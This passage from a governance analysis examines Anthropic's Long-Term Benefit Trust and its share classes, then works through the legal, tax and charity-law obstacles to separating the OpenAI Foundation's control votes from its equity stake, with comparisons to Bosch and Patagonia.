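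Google and Amazon hold non-voting Class N shares, so they cannot use votes to press for a release. Amazon has also agreed to cap its stake at 12%. Their influence comes from the money and computing power they supply, and separating votes from ownership does not protect against this pressure. A trustee who owns no shares can still be told, truthfully, that a delay would leave the company unable to pay for the next round of safety research.

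Bosch's trust rarely faces this problem, since Bosch pays for its research and factories mostly from its own earnings. Bosch also has no public share price. Anthropic is now listed, so if its trust forced a delay, employees would see investors' reaction in the share price within minutes.

The seventh channel is the power to override the trust. If Mowshowitz is right, founders and employees, who both own very valuable stock, can do this together. In 2023 OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision. A vote would give Anthropic's employees a more orderly way to do the same thing.

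It might also make them harder to push into a rash decision. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because they worry about AI, and about half have pledged some of their shares to charity. In a dispute over safety, they might well refuse to back the founders. Anyone who joins a rival loses their Class E stock. This rule keeps competitors' staff out of the vote, but it also excludes people who left because they thought Anthropic was becoming careless and now work at another AI company.

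### A good governance body or a safety body?

Mowshowitz's main complaint is about the trustees. He describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The backgrounds of the four people who held seats in October 2026 support this description. They are experts in global health, national security, economics and astrophysics. None has made a career in AI safety, the first field on Anthropic's list of the expertise it wants in the trust. Paul Christiano, a trustee who had made a career in AI safety, left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

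Anthropic could reply that trustees mainly choose directors, and that an experienced outsider may do this better than a researcher. Kahn reports that Daniela Amodei praised the newest trustee, Christopher Stubbs, for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", a useful quality in someone who may have to judge whether the company's reassurances are good enough. Still, a trust without a safety specialist depends on others to tell it when to worry. The trustees could easily correct this by appointing one to the empty fifth seat.

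*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on a forum for effective altruists, makes a similar complaint about the board, saying that at least one of the trust's directors has shown no concern about the risk of extinction. It also argues that fundraising and competition shape Anthropic's decisions more than formal safeguards do. The financing contracts support this second claim somewhat, since they show that investors have leverage, but they don't show that Anthropic has ever released a model too early because of it.

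Frazier calls the arrangement one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance and "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could have preserved the mission or made the trustees less independent. The same is true of the ten partners at Bosch, but a bad choice of partners would mainly endanger the company.

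The disagreement over Class F is harder to settle. Weinberg and Pau report that Anthropic intended the founders' new votes both to protect them from outside shareholders and to balance the trust's power. Protecting the founders also helps the trust, because without Class F, investors who disliked a delay could fill three board seats and press for changes from there. But balancing the trust's power weakens it, because the founders it is supposed to check now have a guaranteed majority on everything else. Which effect is larger depends on whether the next serious dispute is between Anthropic and its investors or between the trust and the founders.

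Anthropic describes the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". In its prospectus, the company defends the provisions for ending special classes of stock as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". That is a reasonable aim for a company whose technology changes every few months, but the flexibility it gives the founders makes the trustees' position less secure.

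### When the founders leave

Bosch has operated without its founder since he died in 1942, and Anthropic has also planned for its founders' absence. Class T has no expiry date, but Class F disappears once too few founders remain. Class A holders will then decide general votes, including the elections for the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

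KSL reports that board members will then serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year. This makes little difference while the trust keeps its majority, because investors could win every general election and still have only three of seven seats. It would matter if Class T were also gone, because with groups of two, two and three, a hostile investor would need to win at two annual meetings to elect four directors. The rest of the board would therefore have at least a year to respond.

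If the Class T stock passed to someone who did not share Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. But Anthropic already had a legal duty to consider the public before it created the trust. It created the trust because it thought that duty was not enough.

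## What it would take to split the OpenAI Foundation's votes from its stake

Anthropic set up its trust without a stake in the company, so it never had to take one away. The OpenAI Foundation already has both votes and shares, and as a charity it can't give either away as freely as a founder could. It could separate them by moving the votes to a new body, but moving the shares to a separate grant-making charity looks much easier.

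### A control share and $275 billion of ordinary shares

The Foundation controls OpenAI through a special class of stock, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI's nonprofit, the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors as long as it holds this stock. It can also remove them, although the memorandum doesn't describe that power as exclusive. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to merge, or to sell material assets.

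The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power comes from a contract with the company, not from Class N.

Separately, the Foundation owns ordinary shares in OpenAI. These made up 26% of the company when the restructuring closed in October 2025. New investors have since diluted that percentage. Not For Private Gain put it at 22.3% after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, assuming all the money bought new shares. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that more investors followed in November. That would bring the Foundation's share to about 22%.

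| Date | Value of OpenAI | Foundation's share | Value of the stake | Cost of a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion | $13 billion |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | about 22.3% | $190 billion | $19 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | about 22% | $275 billion | $27.5 billion |

The Foundation owns a smaller part of OpenAI than it did a year ago, but a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would now cost it $27.5 billion, twice as much as it would have then. That is more than the $25 billion that the Foundation promised to spend when the restructuring closed, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes. In the earlier model of the overseer's decision, a Foundation that valued its own dollars and the public's equally would order a delay that caused such a fall only if the delay brought the public more than $27.5 billion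 of benefit.

The OpenAI Foundation depends almost entirely on its OpenAI stake for money. It began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, by contrast, could pay for about 20 years of grants from its other investments. The OpenAI Foundation also holds a warrant for extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which makes its finances depend even more on the share price.

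OpenAI presents this dependence as an advantage. It wants the Foundation's resources to grow with the company's long-term value, and says the shared stock aligns incentives "around impact and growth". If AI makes OpenAI enormously valuable, a charity will own a large part of the gains and can spend them on the public. That is a reason for a charity to own the shares, but it would apply equally if a different charity cast the votes.

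The point about incentives is harder to answer because it is the familiar argument that a controller without an economic stake lacks discipline. At OpenAI, that argument has to be weighed against the $27.5 billion financial incentive to avoid a delay.

### Safety decisions that must ignore money

OpenAI could reply that the company's directors aren't allowed to consider the Foundation's loss when they make safety and security decisions. A rule requires them to consider only the mission in those decisions, so they may not weigh the financial interests of stockholders, including the Foundation. California's version of the rule also covers members of the Foundation's safety committee.

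The mission leaves a gap in this rule. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. The Foundation plans to spend its money on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. A director who wanted to approve a risky release could argue that these grants are part of that benefit, so losing $27.5 billion of them would harm the mission. An overseer with no grants to fund could not make this argument on its own behalf.

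The rule also depends on what counts as a safety or security decision, and Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for not saying publicly how it interprets those words. Suppose the directors are deciding whether to delay a product that could put a million people out of work. If OpenAI treats this as an economic question, the directors may weigh the shareholders' interests.

Even where the rule clearly applies, it can only stop directors from openly trading safety for money. A director who would hate to see the Foundation lose $27.5 billion could still sincerely prefer the most reassuring risk estimates, and a split would address that bias better than a rule.

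### Control as a charity's property

A charity's property must keep serving its purposes. The charity can use an asset itself, sell it for what it is worth, or give it to another charity that will use it for compatible purposes. It can't give the asset to an investor or a director's friends.

The power to choose OpenAI's board counts as property in this sense, because people would pay a lot for it. When OpenAI was considering a restructuring in 2024, the nonprofit's chair, Bret Taylor, accepted the general principle by promising that the nonprofit would receive "full value for its current stake" (Fortune, 2024).

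Nobody knows what Class N is worth, since there is no market for it. If control were worth only 1% of the company, Class N would be worth $12.5 billion. The Foundation therefore could not copy Anthropic by giving Class N to a purpose trust for free, because such a trust is not a charity. The trust would have to pay, and the people most likely to lend it $12.5 billion are OpenAI's investors, who would then be financing a change in who oversees the company. In practice, the votes would have to go to another charity, or to a charitable trust with the same mission.

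The rules on private benefit limit who may run that charity. An American charity's earnings may not go to insiders, such as its directors and executives, and it may serve other private interests only incidentally. If Sam Altman and two investors sat on a new body and received Class N for nothing, they could choose the board that sets the company's pay and decides on its products. The tax authority could treat this as an excessive benefit to Altman, who is an insider. An insider who received an excess benefit of $12.5 billion would owe a 25% tax, or about $3.1 billion, and a further 200% tax if the benefit wasn't returned in time.

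A new charity with independent members would avoid this problem, but the Foundation's directors would still have to justify the transfer. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and its directors would need good reasons to think that humanity would be safer if somebody else had the votes. They could cite the $27.5 billion but not much research, since no study seems to compare split companies with others.

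Courts in Delaware usually defer to directors who inform themselves properly and have nothing to gain. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, and whoever receives Class N could remove them from it. A judge might therefore examine the fairness of the deal much more closely. The Foundation could reduce this risk by leaving the decision to Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who are not on the company's board, and giving them their own lawyers and financial advisers.

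Members of the public generally can't enforce these duties in court. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. So in practice, the attorneys general of Delaware and California would decide whether a split could go ahead.

### Moving the votes

California's memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide when, "if ever," to give up control by relinquishing Class N. Delaware's published terms don't provide for this. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit "will retain control and oversight" of the company, including the sole power to appoint its directors. The Foundation could hardly transfer Class N without persuading Delaware to change those terms.

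It would also have to give Delaware advance notice of significant changes in governance, and give California at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors. The notice to California doesn't count unless it includes all material facts. The attorney general may then hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense.

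The memorandum requires 21 days' notice to California but doesn't expressly require the state's approval. That is still enough time to ask a court to stop the transfer, and the attorney general has kept all the usual powers to protect charitable property. After more than a year of negotiations over who should control OpenAI, neither state is likely to ignore the transfer.

A less obvious problem is that the safety committee would stay at the Foundation, along with $275 billion of OpenAI shares, if Class N moved to a new charity and nothing else changed. The new charity would choose the company's directors, but the Foundation would still decide, through the committee, whether to halt a dangerous model, which is the decision the split was meant to separate from the money.

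The committee would therefore have to move with Class N, but both states require it to be a committee of the Foundation. The states wanted to keep the committee out of the company, so moving it to another charity would serve that aim but break the terms they agreed to. The table shows how the main terms would affect each way of splitting the Foundation's votes from its stake.

| Term agreed in October 2025 | Move the votes to a new charity | Move the shares to a new charity |
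|---|---|---|
| The Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors | Delaware would have to agree to a change | unaffected |
| The safety committee belongs to the Foundation | both states would have to agree to a change | unaffected |
| The company needs the Foundation's approval for mergers and changes to its mission | OpenAI would have to rewrite this right for the new holder | unaffected |
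| California receives 21 days' notice of a change of control | applies | probably doesn't apply |
| The company provides staff and technology to the Foundation free of charge | the new charity would need its own contract | the Foundation keeps its contract |

Moving the votes to a new charity would have one advantage. The charity's founders could choose all its members for their expertise in AI safety and lack of history at OpenAI, and could write the rules on appointments and later jobs before anyone took a seat. The Foundation would have to replace most of its own board to get the same result, but it could do that without moving Class N or asking Delaware to give up its most important condition.

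### Moving the shares

The agreements with the attorneys general contain much less about the Foundation's shares. California's list of events that require notice does not include a sale or gift of ordinary stock. Bracy and Orson Aguilar argue in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) that the Foundation can give up its equity "at any time and still control the board", and they regard this as a risk investors should know about. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organisations that has criticised the restructuring.

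Giving the shares to another charity would also fit the rules on charitable property, provided that the new charity's purposes are compatible with OpenAI's mission. Nobody would have to pay for the shares, because they would still serve the public. But the directors would need to explain how giving up $275 billion would help the Foundation's mission. They could answer that the new charity would spend the money on the same causes, and that the Foundation would judge dangerous models more impartially without the stake.

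Delaware's attorney general could object if the gift left the overseer penniless, having also wanted the nonprofit to be able to sustain its mission "far into the future". The Foundation could meet this objection by keeping about 0.1% of the stake, enough for the $300 million endowment that would pay for an independent overseer with 15 staff. It would have to sell those shares and invest the money elsewhere, and pass the warrant on to the new charity.

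The Foundation could instead sell all its shares and keep the proceeds. It would then need no second charity, and a diversified fund of $275 billion could pay for both grants and oversight. But while a gift to another charity could take effect in a day, the Foundation couldn't sell a stake this large quickly. At $50 billion a year, the sale would take five and a half years. During that time the Foundation would care more than ever about the share price, and it would have a strong reason not to announce a delay just before selling its next block.

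A gift would shift the loss from a delay to the new charity and to the hospitals and researchers who hoped for its money. If the Foundation halted a model and OpenAI's value fell by 10%, the new charity could tell newspapers which disease programmes it had to cancel. The Foundation's directors might find that uncomfortable, but they would not have to replace the lost money.

The two charities would need different directors, and neither board should be able to appoint or remove the other's members. If the Foundation appointed the new charity's board, it could in effect keep control of the grants. If the new charity could remove the Foundation's directors, the owner of the shares would indirectly control the votes.

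After such a gift, the Foundation would have to build an oversight staff almost from nothing. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Its known hires worked mainly on grants and general operations, and it had not yet appointed a chief executive. If the grant-makers moved to the new charity along with the shares, the Foundation would have little more than a part-time board and its safety committee.

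The Foundation has a better claim to its company's help than Anthropic's trustees do. The company must give the Foundation the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. But the company's employees may be reluctant to write a report that costs their employer billions, so the Foundation would still need some researchers of its own.

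### Tax limits on business holdings

American tax law distinguishes public charities, which typically have many supporters or a public function, from private foundations, which often get their money from one family or company. Only private foundations face the full limits on owning businesses. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* So it can keep both Class N and its shares without breaking these limits.

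A new charity would have to establish its own tax status. If it received one very large gift and then relied on investment income, it could easily count as a private foundation. That would be a problem if it received the votes, because a private foundation and the people closely connected with it may generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, according to tax authority guidance reproduced by Longterm Wiki. The tax rules normally measure this share by the power to elect directors. Class N carries all or nearly all of that power, so its new holder could have about five times the permitted share.

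The charity that received the shares would be much safer. A private foundation may own any amount of non-voting stock, as long as people connected with it hold no more than 20% of the votes. If OpenAI's ordinary shares carry no vote in the election of directors, the whole stake could qualify. If the tax authority counted the shares as voting stock, a holding of about 22% would be slightly above the normal limit. But the limit rises to 35% when an unrelated party has effective control of the company, and in a proper split the Foundation would be that party.

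American law would therefore treat a private foundation more favourably if it held OpenAI's ordinary shares than if it held Class N shares, much as German tax law in the 1960s favoured a Bosch charity that had no voting rights.

In 2018, Congress added an exception for wholly owned companies. Lawyers often associate this exception with the food company Newman's Own. It lets a private foundation own all of a company's voting stock if the foundation did not buy its shares, the company pays the foundation all its net operating income apart from reasonable reserves, and the company's management is sufficiently independent of the foundation and its donors. An arrangement that splits votes from profits can't qualify, because the exception requires one foundation to have both. OpenAI couldn't qualify even without a split, since other shareholders own about 78% of it and it needs its income to pay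 for computing power.

Critics might welcome the 5% payout rule that comes with private foundation status. It would require a new charity with $275 billion in assets to spend almost $14 billion a year. The OpenAI Foundation, which has no such duty, gave away about $41 million in 2025 and announced in March 2026 that it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. To meet the payout rule, the new charity would have to sell or donate OpenAI shares every year.

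### What OpenAI could borrow from Patagonia

Patagonia shows that an American company can separate votes from economic ownership almost completely. In September 2022 the founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all the voting stock, about 2% of the shares, to a purpose trust. They gave the other 98%, which carries no votes, to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends Patagonia's dividends on protecting the environment.

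Neither recipient is a charity in the strict legal sense. The trust exists to preserve Patagonia's values and independence. Holdfast is a social welfare organisation, a nonprofit that pays no tax on most of its income, may lobby freely and may take some part in election campaigns. It isn't subject to the limits on private foundations' business holdings. Donors to such organisations get no income tax deduction, and the family paid about $17.5 million in gift tax on the shares it gave the trust.

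The Chouinards could do this because they owned the shares. They could have sold Patagonia, left it to their children or given it to a stranger, and once they had paid the gift tax, the government did not care who received the votes. The OpenAI Foundation, however, holds its property for a charitable mission, and it cannot pay a tax for permission to give that property to somebody outside the charitable sector.

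OpenAI would therefore have to use a charity or charitable trust in place of Patagonia's purpose trust, and a charity in place of Holdfast. A social welfare organisation such as Holdfast could receive charitable money only under strict conditions, because it can spend its other money in ways that a charity cannot.

Unlike OpenAI, Patagonia also had no outside investors to object, so the family could change everything at once. Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI when the restructuring closed, and employees and other investors owned 47%. These shareholders can't stop the Foundation from giving away its own ordinary shares unless a contract restricts this, but many would care who received Class N.

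Patagonia's split is also an imperfect model of independence, because the family helps guide the trust that holds the votes. A family that has just given away a fortune may well be a good steward of a clothing company, but the equivalent at OpenAI would be letting the company's founders help choose their own overseer.

### OpenAI, its critics and the stock market listing

OpenAI has shown no interest in a split, and a separate charity for the shares would add a third board to the two it already has. OpenAI could also no longer tell the public that the charity in charge is one of the richest in the world and gets richer whenever the company's value rises.

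The critics mostly object to how much the nonprofit gave up in 2025. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz argues that the nonprofit traded stronger control and a much larger financial claim for weaker control and 26% of the shares, and he estimates the loss at hundreds of billions of dollars. Under the old structure, OpenAI capped investors' profits, and the nonprofit was due to receive whatever the company earned above the caps. If Mowshowitz is right, the attorneys general have already let a charity give up property for too little, and they would have good reason to be stricter the next time OpenAI proposes to transfer some of it.

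Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) is less harsh about the final terms. It calls the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan, chiefly because of the rule on safety decisions and the power to halt releases. The group has since concentrated on whether the Foundation uses these powers. It demands oversight staff and more directors who do not sit on the company's board, which would make the Foundation more independent without any transfer of shares.

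Meeting those demands would cost much less than a split and could take effect sooner. A well-staffed Foundation would learn of a danger earlier, but it would still lose the $27.5 billion if it acted. If it gave up its shares without hiring staff, it might not learn of the danger at all. OpenAI would need both reforms, and hiring the staff should probably come first because it requires nobody's permission.

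Testimony in the May 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI gave some support to the idea that oversight needs a body of its own. Taylor, in remarks quoted by Not For Private Gain, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He was answering a question about research staff, so this may not fully describe how the Foundation sees its job. Still, if the chair of both boards thinks of the Foundation mainly as a source of grants, its directors may give the grants most of their attention. If the Foundation had given its shares away, overseeing the company would be its only job.

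Aguilar and Bracy have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to make OpenAI disclose the risks to investors of having a charity in charge. They also report that California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. Investors may be reassured that the Foundation loses money whenever other shareholders do, and may pay less for shares if that could suddenly change. This would be a cost of the split even if the Foundation never ordered a delay. If news of the split cut OpenAI's value by 2%, the shares due to go to the new charity would lose $5.5 billion.

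OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, so the Foundation would do better to decide before then. Investors would know from the prospectus that the controller had no stake, and could pay accordingly. If the Foundation waited until after the listing, new shareholders could complain that the controller stood to share their losses when they bought in. Critics also want OpenAI to confirm that Class N and the safety committee's contract will survive the listing, and lawyers already revising those documents could prepare the share transfer at the same time.

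Even after giving its shares away, the Foundation would have to consider the company's need for capital. In July 2026, OpenAI had more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres, according to a report cited by Deutscher. A long delay could make investors unwilling to fund those commitments.
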